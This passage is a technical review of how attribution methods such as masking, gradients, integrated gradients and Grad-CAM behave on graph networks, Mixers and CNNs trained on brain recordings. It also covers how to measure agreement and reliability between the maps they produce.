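A graph layer partly refills a masked region with signal from its neighbours. In the earlier example of a region with five neighbours, the layer gives the region's own signal and each neighbour's signal a weight of 1/6. If all six signals are equal, setting the region's signal to zero still leaves its row of the layer's output at 83% of the original value. In a dense layer with a separate weight for each region, nothing replaces the masked region's lost contribution.

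Masking a whole brain network leaves fewer signals from which the graph layer can refill a region. If four of the region's five neighbours belong to the same brain network as the region, only one of the six signals remains, and the row falls to 17%. When BrainNetX instead keeps only one brain network, the graph layer spreads that network's signals to linked regions that should be empty. Refilling can therefore affect both halves of the BrainNetX score in STpGCN.

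Masking causes a different problem in the Mixer, which rescales each patch's features to a common range. Suppose masking removes a patch's whole signal and leaves only small constants from the first layer, such as 0.01 and −0.01. Rescaling turns these into 1 and −1, the same values it would produce from 5 and −5. The next layer can therefore receive values as large from an empty patch as from a real one. It is unclear how much this changes the Mixer's maps of brain data.

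### Confident predictions hide redundant regions

Masking and gradients both run into trouble when a network is very confident. In the earlier example, regions A and B are both +1 for faces and −1 for houses. Two networks now compute the probability of a face as

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z_1 = 4A + 4B, \qquad z_2 = 8A$$

where z is the log-odds, the quantity that the network turns into a probability. The networks give the same output on every real scan, and on a face scan that output is 0.9997. Their scores on that scan are very different.

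| Score | First network, A | First network, B | Second network, A | Second network, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0 |
| Masking, drop in probability | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Masking, drop in log-odds | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

When A is masked, the first neural network can still use B and gives its answer a probability of 0.98. Each region therefore seems unimportant, although masking both would lower the probability by 0.50. BrainNetX avoids this problem when the redundant regions belong to the same brain network, but not when they belong to different ones. Measuring the drop in log-odds would help in both cases.

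The gradients are tiny because the probability is almost flat near 1. Its slope with respect to z is about 750 times as steep at even odds as it is here. A map that averages gradients over many scans therefore mostly reflects the scans with predicted probabilities closer to even odds. A graph network and a Mixer with the same accuracy may produce such probabilities for different scans, which would give them different average maps.

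Gradients can also fluctuate a lot between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this but does not remove effects of the architecture. In an image benchmark, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) found that gradient methods did worse on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. They attribute this to the windows.

### Baselines and attention weights

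Integrated gradients work well for the confident network, but they require a choice of baseline. Each score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, the region's signal minus its baseline value, so a region whose signal equals the baseline scores zero however strongly the output depends on it. If a region has a value of 3 on this scan and averages 3 across all scans, it can get a large score with a baseline of zeros but scores zero when the baseline is the average scan.

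A linear network's output changes evenly as the scan fades to the baseline, but the Mixer's rescaling can compensate for much of the fading until the signal is very weak. More of the Mixer's score may therefore come from inputs that look nothing like real scans.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tested two attribution baselines on a network that detects depression from EEG and found similar channel rankings. One baseline was all zeros. They describe the other as random noise in the methods but as specific to each person in the results, so it is hard to know which one they compared with zeros.

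Attention weights show how heavily each token counts in a weighted average, but not the value it contributes. This limits them as attributions, even though they seem to avoid these choices because the network computes them anyway. Suppose a model gives region A a weight of 0.9 and region B a weight of 0.1, and their values are 0 and 5. The weighted average is 0.5, all of it from B. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls attention at best a partial attribution for this reason and describes the debate over its use as unsettled.

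Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reaches the output. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of their eight architectures. It cannot produce a map for the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention weights.

### Nine methods on three fMRI datasets

Thomas and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of attribution methods on fMRI, using three datasets. Two came from the motor and working-memory tasks of the Human Connectome Project, with 44 people each. The third had 58 people who either felt painful heat or thought about a break-up while looking at a photo of their former partner.

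Thomas and colleagues summarised each trial as a single map of brain activity, then trained three-dimensional convolutional networks to recognise the mental state. They trained ten networks per dataset, varying the seed and the split between training and validation data. On people held out of training, the networks averaged 95.6% accuracy for the five movements, 84.5% for the four types of picture and 89.0% for telling heat from rejection.

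They then applied nine attribution methods to every network and judged the maps by two criteria. The first was similarity to a standard statistical analysis of which voxels were more or less active in each mental state. They measured this with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. The second was faithfulness, which they measured with the masking test described earlier.

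| Methods | Match with activation statistics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | higher | lower |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | lower | higher |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP | lower | higher |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | lower | higher |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to a scan with its response to a reference, and DeepLIFT SHAP averages this comparison over many references.

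No method did well on both criteria. Thomas and colleagues explain this trade-off by redundancy. A mental state often involves large clusters of voxels with similar signals, and a network may need only some of them. A faithful map then shows only that subset, while the statistical analysis shows the whole cluster. Thomas and colleagues argue that gradients show more of the voxels the network is sensitive to, and so agree more closely with the statistical analysis.

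The faithfulness test may also favour some methods by design. For a linear model, the effect of setting a voxel to zero is exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Zeroing a voxel that is already near zero has little effect, even if its gradient is steep. This may account for much of the gap between the plain gradient, which ranked among the less faithful methods, and its product with the input, which ranked among the more faithful ones. Replacing voxels with something other than zeros could show whether the ranking holds.

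In two further checks, Thomas and colleagues compared each map with one from a network with random weights and one from a network trained on shuffled labels. A good method should produce maps that differ clearly from the original in both checks. Gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP did best, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did nearly as well.

The study tested only convolutional networks, so it cannot show whether the same methods would outperform the others on a graph network or a Mixer. It does show that the choice of attribution method can substantially change a map even when the data and trained networks stay the same.

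### The best method depends on the model

EEG provides the clearest evidence from brain recordings that an attribution method's quality depends on the model's architecture. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) applied six methods to five pretrained EEG models. Four were transformers, and the fifth, EEGMamba, was a state-space model, which processes a recording as a sequence without attention.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced one channel at a time with its average value and recorded the drop in the model's output. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and each method's channel scores. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the channels in the same order as the drops did. The table shows results for five of the methods on normal recordings from a clinical dataset.

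| Model | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | Masking | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| EEGMamba | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| LaBraM | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| EEGPT | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.72 | not available |
| BIOT | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 0.65 |

Ma and Wang conclude that no method was best for all models. Masking was nearly perfect on EEGMamba but tended to rank the channels in the wrong order on BIOT. Grad-CAM was poor on most models but was the best method for BIOT.

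Masking should have had an advantage, because the faithfulness test itself masks channels. On abnormal recordings it came first for all five models, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99, so its failure on normal recordings in BIOT is surprising. One possible reason is that Ma and Wang added up scores for separate time segments, while the test masked a channel for the whole recording. If a model can use one segment in place of another, the two procedures can give different rankings.

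The exact numbers in the table are less certain than they look, because the results for each class appear to come from a single person's recording and the models may not have been equally accurate. Ma and Wang suspect that LaBraM and BIOT scored poorly partly because they had learned the task less well. Differences between rows may therefore reflect accuracy as well as architecture. This is less of a problem when comparing methods within a row, and the order of the methods also changes from model to model.

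In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared maps between architectures directly. They fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer on data from 2,754 people to detect Alzheimer's disease from single slices of structural MRI scans. Nine of their eleven attribution methods worked on both architectures.

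For each method, the Dice coefficient measured the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in the two networks' average maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections. Two random selections of this size would score about 0.1. On coronal slices, which show the brain from the front, the overlap was 0.67 for LIME and 0.64 for plain gradients, but the networks' Grad-CAM maps generally had little in common. Whether the two networks appeared to largely agree therefore depended on which method a researcher used.

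LIME's high overlap may be partly due to its coarse maps, since large blobs overlap more easily than scattered pixels. Martin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's low overlap may reflect its origin as a method for convolutional networks. They also suggest that the networks may have used different but redundant features, and add that the zeros they used for masking can carry information in an MRI scan.

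On sagittal slices, which show the brain from the side, the networks' top pixels hardly overlapped under any of the nine methods, so the choice of method is less likely to explain the difference. The two networks probably did rely on different parts of the image. Their accuracies were about as close as on coronal slices, with gaps of 2.9 and 3.5 percentage points.

### Why close agreement can be weak evidence

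In some studies, attribution methods agree almost perfectly. *MAC-Net* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) trained a dense network to predict cognitive scores from the task activity of 94 brain regions in 6,500 children. The feature rankings from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input had rank correlations above 0.996.

But the three methods are closely related. They all combine slopes with the difference between the input and a baseline, which in each case was zero, the average in the training data. On a linear model they would give exactly the same scores. Part of MAC-Net is linear, because age, sex, scanner and similar variables enter only at the last layer. The agreement therefore suggests that the rest of the network was also close to linear between the baseline and a typical child's data. A different kind of method might still have given a different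 ranking.

Rahman and colleagues note that credit can shift between correlated features without changing the predictions much. They trained three other architectures, including a graph network, on the same data, but report the agreement only for MAC-Net. The exact ranking of regions also varied across the five cross-validation folds.

The EEG study of depression shows that attribution methods can agree less when their baselines differ. Šarčević and Frid found a rank correlation of 0.93 between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but only 0.36 to 0.44 between DeepSHAP and the other methods. Grad-CAM cannot score individual channels, so they supplemented it with the gradient multiplied by the input, which is closely related to integrated gradients. For DeepSHAP, they used 40 random training samples as baselines instead of zeros. These choices may therefore explain the high and low correlations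 as much as the theories behind the methods do.

### Separating the method from the architecture

If each architecture has its own attribution method, researchers cannot tell whether the architecture or the method caused a difference in the highlighted regions. *BrainMAP* has this problem because its comparison of four models used two attribution methods, GNNExplainer for graph networks and another specific to Mamba, a state-space model. The comparison used Hit@10, which scores how well a model's top ten regions match the motor regions chosen by experts.

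| Model | Attribution method | Accuracy on seven task categories (%) | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResGCN | GNNExplainer | 93.8 | 6.3 |
| GraphGPS | GNNExplainer | 92.1 | 8.8 |
| Graph-Mamba | Mamba-specific | 94.2 | 15.0 |
| BrainMAP | Mamba-specific | 94.7 | 19.4 |

Both models explained with the Mamba-specific method matched the experts better than either model explained with GNNExplainer. The differences between models explained with the same method are much smaller.

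A crossed design separates the two causes by applying every method to every architecture, with several seeds for each architecture. After rescaling the maps to a common range, one can write a region's score as

$$m_{aks} = \mu + \alpha_a + \kappa_k + (\alpha\kappa)_{ak} + \varepsilon_{aks}$$

for architecture a, method k and seed s. The average score is μ. The term α_a is the part of the difference that an architecture shows under every method, and κ_k is the part that a method adds on every architecture. The term (ακ)_{ak} covers cases where a method behaves differently on different architectures, and ε covers the variation between training runs.

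Suppose masking gives a visual region an average score across seeds of 0.2 in a graph network and 0.8 in a Mixer, while integrated gradients give it 0.6 in both. The architectures differ only under masking, so refilling or unfamiliar inputs could be responsible. If integrated gradients also gave 0.2 and 0.8, it would be more likely that the Mixer depends on the region more than the graph network does. Neither pattern would be strong evidence if the Mixer's score varied between 0.2 and 0.8 from seed to seed.

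Earlier studies used parts of this design. Thomas and colleagues applied nine methods across ten training runs, but to only one type of architecture. Martin and colleagues applied nine methods to two architectures and compared only one average map for each. Working with images, Nishankar and colleagues applied 11 methods to all eight of their architectures and two more methods to a single transformer. They found that the ranking of methods on a convolutional network did not reliably hold for transformers.

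Training STpGCN, ST-GCN and the Mixer on the 23 tasks with five seeds each would produce 15 networks. Adding more attribution methods takes comparatively little extra work, because they can all use the same networks and held-out scans. The methods should not all use zeros as replacement values or baselines, or they could share the same error. Masking could also use signals from other people's scans, and integrated gradients could use real scans as baselines. The comparison would have to exclude GNNExplainer and attention rollout, because neither can produce a map for the Mixer.

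## Measuring agreement between maps, and what comparisons have found

A crossed design produces many maps, so researchers need a number for how similar any two are. Many studies just compare the maps by eye. To interpret a correlation of, say, 0.45, researchers have to compare it with the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated maps, and with the agreement between two training runs of the same architecture.

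### Rank correlation and shared top regions

Rank correlation uses all the regions. The usual version, Spearman's, ranks the regions in each map from highest to lowest score and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between region i's ranks in the two maps. (This formula assumes that there are no ties.) The result is 1 if both maps put the regions in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 on average for unrelated maps. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter if one network's scores are ten times as large as the other's. It does matter whether the scores have a sign. A region with a large negative score comes last in a signed map but near the top in a map of absolute values, so both maps must follow the same convention.

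Papers often show only the highest-scoring regions, so the overlap between two such lists is closer to what readers notice. If two lists of k regions have m in common, their Jaccard overlap is m/(2k − m), the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct regions across the two lists.

Some overlap occurs by chance. Two random lists of 36 out of 360 regions share 3.6 regions on average, because each region in one list has a 10% chance of being in the other. This gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05 (3.6 shared regions out of 68.4 different regions in the two lists). Two such lists share eight or more regions only about 2% of the time. Longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 180 regions share 90 on average, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

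Rank correlation and top-k overlap can give opposite impressions of how similar two maps are. Suppose two maps rank 360 regions identically, except that the regions ranked 1 to 36 in one map are ranked 37 to 72 in the other, and vice versa. Their rank correlation is 0.99, yet their top-36 lists have no region in common. If two maps instead have the same top 36 regions in the same order, but the order of the other 324 is unrelated, the lists overlap perfectly and the rank correlation is only about 0.27. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

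### Why smooth maps agree too easily

Neighbouring regions often have similar scores, partly because their signals are similar and partly because some attribution methods blur the map. This makes high correlations between unrelated maps more likely. If both maps happen to have a large patch of high scores in the same place, they match in dozens of regions at once.

Ordinary significance tests don't account for this because they treat all regions as independent. With 360 independent regions, the rank correlation between unrelated maps has a standard deviation of 1/√359, or 0.05, so a correlation above 0.10 would be unusual. But if the regions form 36 blocks of ten, with identical scores within each block, each map has only 36 independent values. The standard deviation is then 0.17, and a correlation of 0.3 would not be unusual. The BrainNetX maps from the 23-task study have at most 17 different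 values. Even if all 17 brain networks had the same number of regions, correlations of almost 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

A spin test accounts for this smoothness. Researchers represent each hemisphere as a sphere, rotate one of the maps by a random angle, and give each region the score that lands on it. The rotated map is about as smooth as the original but no longer lines up with the anatomy. They correlate it with the other map and repeat this thousands of times to see what correlations arise by chance. If 8% of the rotations give a correlation of at least 0.45, an observed correlation of 0.45 is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though an ordinary test on 360 regions would give a tiny p-value. The same rotations can provide a chance level for top-k overlap.

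Spin tests cannot handle deep structures such as the hippocampus, which do not fit on the sphere. The inner wall of each hemisphere includes an area without cortex, so some regions get no score after a rotation. The test also shows only how surprising the correlation is and leaves its value unchanged.

### Correcting for variation between training runs

Suppose the maps of a graph network and an MLP-Mixer correlate at only 0.45, while the maps of two Mixers trained with different seeds on different people correlate at 0.5. Much of the difference between the graph network's map and the Mixer's would then have appeared without any change of architecture.

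Statisticians have an old correction for this problem. Let the map from one training run of model A be t_A + e_A, where t_A is the average map over many runs and e_A is how far this run deviates from it. The reliability of the map is the share of its variance that comes from t_A,

$$r_{AA} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t_A)}{\mathrm{Var}(t_A) + \mathrm{Var}(e_A)}$$

which is also the correlation one would expect between two runs of model A. If the deviations of models A and B are unrelated, they add to the variance of each map but not to the covariance between the maps. The observed correlation r_AB is therefore smaller than the correlation between the average maps, which is

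$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.45/√0.30 = 0.82. The average maps of the two architectures would be quite similar, and most of the apparent disagreement would be variation between runs. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be only 0.47, and the architectures really would produce different maps.

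Averaging several runs has a similar effect. The average of ten maps with a reliability of r has a reliability of 10r/(1 + 9r), so reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 rise to 0.91 and 0.94. The observed correlation between the same two architectures would then be about 0.76 instead of 0.45. A study that averages many runs will therefore tend to find more agreement than one that compares single networks, even if the architectures differ equally in both.

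The correction assumes that the two maps' deviations are unrelated, which is often false when both models learn from the same people. If the faces in a dataset happen to drive one region unusually strongly, both maps may highlight it. The observed correlation is then too high, and dividing it by the reliabilities makes it higher still. To avoid this, one can split the people into two halves, train the graph network on one half and the Mixer on the other, and also measure each model's reliability between halves. Measuring reliability only between seeds would leave out the variation between groups of people.

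### How reliable the maps are

The best evidence on reliability comes from models that predict behaviour from functional connectivity. In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) used resting scans of healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them in half, and trained the same kind of regression model on each half to predict a cognitive score. They compared the two sets of weights and repeated the procedure 100 times.

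They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). One version of it, for two maps f₁ and f₂ with K scores each, is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{1}{K s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_{1,k} - \bar f\big)\big(f_{2,k} - \bar f\big)$$

where f̄ and s² are the mean and variance of all the scores in both maps together. Identical maps have an ICC of 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if the scores in one map are generally higher or more spread out than in the other.

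The models predicted cognition modestly, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between predicted and actual scores, but the ICC of their weights was below 0.3. Models that predicted sex had a higher ICC, about 0.5. Doubling the sample to 800 people, using activation patterns instead of raw weights, avoiding sparse models and using fewer connections all raised the ICC a little, but it stayed below 0.4 for cognition.

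Tian and Zalesky also warn against measuring reliability by comparing weights across cross-validation folds, as many studies do. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, or 89% of the people, so similar weights are to be expected. Ye and colleagues trained their 23-task models on ten such folds, so even comparing the ten maps from each model would have overstated how reliable the maps were.

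With many more people, some maps become much more reliable. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used data from 5,260 unrelated children in the ABCD study to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from connectivity between 419 regions. They grouped the study's sites into ten clusters and split the clusters into two halves in all 126 possible ways, with about 2,630 children in each half. The table shows their averages for the 16 cognitive measures.

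| Model | Accuracy (r) | ICC of activation patterns | ICC of raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.76 | not applicable |

The raw weights remained unreliable even with 2,630 children, and were less reliable than activation patterns from just 200. For kernel ridge regression, the activation patterns were less reliable for personality (0.57) and mental health (0.53) than for cognition. A random forest has no regression weights, so Chen, Ooi and colleagues used a form of permutation importance instead, which had an ICC of 0.01.

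Outcomes that were easier to predict also had more reliable maps. For kernel ridge regression, accuracy and the reliability of the activation patterns correlated at 0.78 across the 36 measures. This relationship did not hold between models, so a more accurate architecture need not have a more reliable map. Linear ridge regression predicted cognition best, but its activation patterns were less reliable than those of kernel ridge regression, which predicted cognition worst.

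### Agreement between regression models

Chen, Ooi and colleagues also compared the activation patterns of different models trained on the same half of the children, and found average correlations between models of 0.63 to 0.97. The random forest's patterns resembled those of the three linear models, especially for cognition, even though a random forest works very differently.

Similar predictions guarantee similar activation patterns, so some of this agreement was to be expected. The models also shared their training data. No model's patterns had a reliability above 0.76, so applying the correction to the highest correlation would give at least 0.97/0.76 = 1.28, which is impossible for a correlation. Chance features of the sample must have shifted both maps in the same direction. For the two most similar models, using different children changed the map more than switching models did.

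### Reliable maps can still be wrong

Chen, Ooi and colleagues proved that reliability is necessary for a correct map but not sufficient. Let m* be the correct map, m_S the map from a sample S of people, and m̄ the average map over all possible samples. The expected squared error of the map splits into two parts:

$$E\,\lVert m^* - m_S\rVert^2 = \lVert m^* - \bar m\rVert^2 + E\,\lVert \bar m - m_S\rVert^2$$

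The last term is the variation between samples, which is small when the map is reliable. The term before it is the bias, the distance between the average map and the correct one. More people or more training runs can reduce the variation without reducing the bias. For example, a very deep linear graph network would produce maps that reflect only each region's number of links. These maps would be almost perfectly reliable but contain no information about the task.

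The same caution applies to agreement between architectures. Two models could produce very similar maps because both rely on head motion, or because both were explained with a masking method that favours large brain networks.

Another of their results helps to explain why accuracy does not guarantee a correct map. If the target really is a linear function of the regions plus noise, and a model's weights differ from the true ones by Δw, then the expected prediction error is

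$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}) + E\big[\Delta w^{\top} C\, \Delta w\big]$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the regions. With the identical regions A and B from earlier, every entry of C is the same, so an error of Δw = (1, −1) adds nothing to the prediction error. In general, errors in the weights cost little accuracy if they lie along directions in which the data barely vary, and redundant regions create many such directions.

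### Networks that agreed

*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compared two fully connected networks and two graph networks on autism classification and found that their maps were largely consistent. All four models had similar accuracy, around 70% with the best inputs. This appears to be good evidence that graph networks and fully connected networks can find the same regions.

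However, the graphs in that study link people, not brain regions. In the simpler graph network, each node is one of the 870 participants, and links connect people scanned at the same site. A graph layer therefore mixes the features of different people but, like a dense layer, has separate weights for each brain feature. All four networks could weight brain features freely, whereas STpGCN mixes the signals of linked regions, so the agreement among the four is weak evidence about graph networks like STpGCN.

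The four networks also received inputs that a simpler model had already selected. A ridge classifier reduced the 19,900 functional connections to 4,000, and a similar step reduced 1,417 structural features to 800. To score a region, the researchers added up the scores of its connections. A region with many selected connections would therefore tend to score highly in all four networks, even if the networks weighted individual connections very differently.

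The main text describes the agreement only in words, without a correlation or an overlap. It does report how stable each network's maps were. For each person, the researchers took five networks of the same type, trained on different sets of people, and divided each feature's average score across the five by its standard deviation. The plain fully connected network had the most stable maps. Any two training sets shared three quarters of their people, so these figures probably overstate the stability of all the networks. Still, the differences between networks are a reason to measure reliability separately for each architecture.

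Kaestner, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Adding the third dimension*, measured agreement between maps using structural MRI. They trained two versions of a convolutional network to distinguish 589 people with temporal lobe epilepsy from 589 healthy people. One version used three-dimensional filters, and the other used two-dimensional filters, treating the 113 slices of each scan as separate input channels. Their median accuracies were 86.4% and 83.0%, respectively.

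Gradient maps from the two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions of the network, averaged within the regions of an atlas, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both maps highlighted the inner and lower temporal lobe, the cerebellum and structures near the middle of the brain. The three-dimensional network's map emphasised the top regions more strongly and was less scattered.

Several features of the design favoured a high correlation. The two networks had the same basic layout and were trained on scans from the same people. Each map was an average over 50 networks, from ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, which removes most of the variation between runs. Kaestner and colleagues also smoothed the scans with a 10 mm filter and tested the correlation without accounting for similarity between neighbouring regions. A correlation of 0.90 is too high to dismiss for these reasons, but two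 single networks might have agreed much less.

### Networks that disagreed

In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven convolutional networks to classify schizophrenia, using scans of 101 people with the condition and 91 healthy people. All seven networks had an average accuracy above 70%, with no significant differences between them, but the researchers describe most of the saliency maps as highly divergent.

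Four of the seven networks failed a basic check because too much of their Grad-CAM score lay outside the brain. Jelitzki and colleagues dropped a fifth network because its maps for patients and healthy people were centred on nearly the same point. For the remaining two, BrainID and ResNet18, they selected the 1% of voxels where the maps of patients and healthy people differed most strongly.

The two networks' selected voxels did not overlap. But when Jelitzki and colleagues looked up which atlas regions contained these voxels, both networks had voxels in two regions of the right frontal lobe, the superior frontal gyrus and part of the inferior frontal gyrus. Whether the networks agreed therefore depended on the size of the spatial unit. The atlas comparison was lenient, since networks could select opposite ends of a region and still count as agreeing. The voxel comparison was strict because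 Grad-CAM produces large blobs. If the top 1% of voxels form one or two blobs in each map, even related maps can easily have no voxels in common.

It is also hard to attribute the differences to architecture, because some networks started from random weights and others from weights learned on other data, including videos of human movement, and the input scans had different resolutions. The maps came from the best-performing network of each type, so there is no measure of how much maps from two networks of the same type would have differed.

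Ding and colleagues compared the top 40 of 360 regions for ten models of fMRI data, again by eye. Two random lists of this length would share 4.4 regions on average, so they could have counted the shared regions to test whether the models agreed more than expected by chance. In a separate comparison, they mapped the regions highlighted by the best graph-type model and the best time-series model for each of several diseases. Most of these regions fitted clinical findings, but Ding and colleagues concluded that the results were "not yet converging". The two types of model again received different inputs.

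### Partial agreement in EEG and MEG

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared large EEG models pretrained on unlabelled recordings and then trained on specific tasks. They mapped five of these models and EEGNet, a small convolutional network, on five tasks. Averaged over ten datasets, the six models' balanced accuracies differed by at most six percentage points.

The maps often highlighted the expected electrodes. For movement and imagined movement, these were near the top of the head, over the motor cortex. For a task with visual stimuli, they were at the back of the head, over the visual cortex. A separate test supports this broad pattern, because on most datasets, setting the expected electrodes to zero lowered the models' accuracy more than setting control electrodes to zero.

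The details varied more. For imagined movement, three of the six models also highlighted electrodes at the front of the head, which probably picked up eye movements, while two others did not. This difference can matter because a decoder that relies on eye movements may be accurate for the wrong reason. For seizure detection, one model's map was concentrated on electrodes over the temporal lobe, and the other models' maps were diffuse.

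Širca and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They also had to use a different attribution method for two of the models, because their main method was numerically unstable on them. One of the two, BrainOmni, had the most diffuse maps. The cause could be the attribution method or the model's design, which combines the electrodes into abstract units before its main layers.

For MEG, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, *Feature Attribution-Based Explanation Comparison of Magnetoencephalography Decoding Models* (2025) reports that the similarity between models' explanations correlated with their decoding performance on two datasets. Better models may find the same real signals, but the correlation could also arise because their maps are less noisy. For example, if the average maps of any two models correlate at 0.8, single maps will correlate at 0.72 for two accurate models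 with a reliability of 0.9 each, but at only 0.32 for two inaccurate models with a reliability of 0.4 each. Correcting for reliability would show whether noise fully explains the correlation. The MEG study also used the features that models agreed on to improve weaker models.

### Why some comparisons find more agreement

The table lists the comparisons that used the same kind of input for all models and gave a number or a clear description of the agreement. It includes the comparison of STpGCN and the MLP-Mixer.

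| Comparison | Main difference between models | People | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ooi and colleagues | type of regression model | about 2,630 | connection | r = 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Kaestner and colleagues | 2D or 3D filters | 1,178 | atlas region | ρ = 0.90 |
| *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* | links between people or none | 870 | atlas region | "largely consistent" |
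| Jelitzki and colleagues | design, pretraining and resolution | 192 | voxel | no overlap in top 1% |
| Ye and colleagues | graph network or Mixer | over 1,000 | group of areas | no shared area for 12 of 23 tasks |

Larger spatial units seem to increase agreement. The best evidence is the schizophrenia study, in which the same two maps had no top voxels in common but shared two atlas regions. In the autism study, too, the models agreed on broad areas while the importance of individual regions varied. But large units do not guarantee agreement, since the BrainNetX maps divide the brain into only 17 networks, and STpGCN and the Mixer still had completely different lists for about half of the tasks.

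Similar architectures may also help maps agree. The two epilepsy networks were close relatives, and the four autism networks all had separate weights for each brain feature. But the random forest agreed well with linear models despite its different architecture, at least when the comparison used activation patterns. STpGCN and ST-GCN are close relatives that use the same graph, yet their lists of top areas differed for 15 of the 23 tasks.

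The epilepsy and schizophrenia studies both used structural MRI and convolutional networks but got opposite results, so the type of input is a poor predictor of whether maps agree. The disease could explain the difference. Temporal lobe epilepsy often damages the hippocampus and nearby areas, which gives every network a clear signal in the same place, whereas the changes in schizophrenia are subtle and spread over much of the brain.

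But the epilepsy study also had six times as many people, more accurate networks and a different attribution method, and it averaged over 50 networks instead of using one network per architecture. Any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. Together, the comparisons provide too little evidence to say how much each factor matters, especially since none of the neural network studies corrected the agreement between architectures for the reliability of each architecture's maps.

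The epilepsy networks offer a simple way to test one of these explanations, small sample size. Kaestner and colleagues also trained both versions on only 300 scans, and each reached a median accuracy of 71.7%, close to that of the schizophrenia classifiers. If the maps from these networks correlated far below 0.90, a small sample would be enough to make two similar architectures produce different maps, even for a disease with a clear location in the brain.

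## Tests of whether a map reflects the data

Two networks can share a bias, so agreement between their maps cannot validate either one. Researchers therefore also test each map on its own. Most tests change one thing, such as the network's weights, the labels or the regions available for training, and measure how the map or the network's accuracy changes. A map can pass one test and fail another because the tests measure different things.

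### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. In one, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random values and compute the map again. The random weights contain nothing learned from the task, so whatever the two maps share must come from the architecture, the attribution method or the input. In the other, researchers shuffle the labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its map with the original. The new network is trained on the same inputs, but the shuffled labels have no real relationship to them.

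Adebayo and colleagues applied both tests to image classifiers. When they randomised a large network layer by layer, starting at the output, the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even after every learned weight had been randomised. With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random. The absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones, but the signs became random almost immediately.

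Multiplying by the input explains this result. Suppose three regions have signals of 5, 1 and 0.2. A linear model with random weights of 0.7, −1.3 and 0.9 gives them scores of 3.5, −1.3 and 0.18. Another, with random weights of −1.2, 0.6 and −1.4, gives −6, 0.6 and −0.28. Both models rank the regions in the same order by absolute score, because the signals differ much more than the weights do. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, whatever the model's weights. A brain map could therefore highlight regions with strong signals regardless of what the network has learned.

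A map can also reflect the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single convolutional layer with a random filter produces gradient maps that look like the output of an edge detector. Maps from very deep linear graph networks similarly reflect each region's number of links, whether or not the network has been trained.

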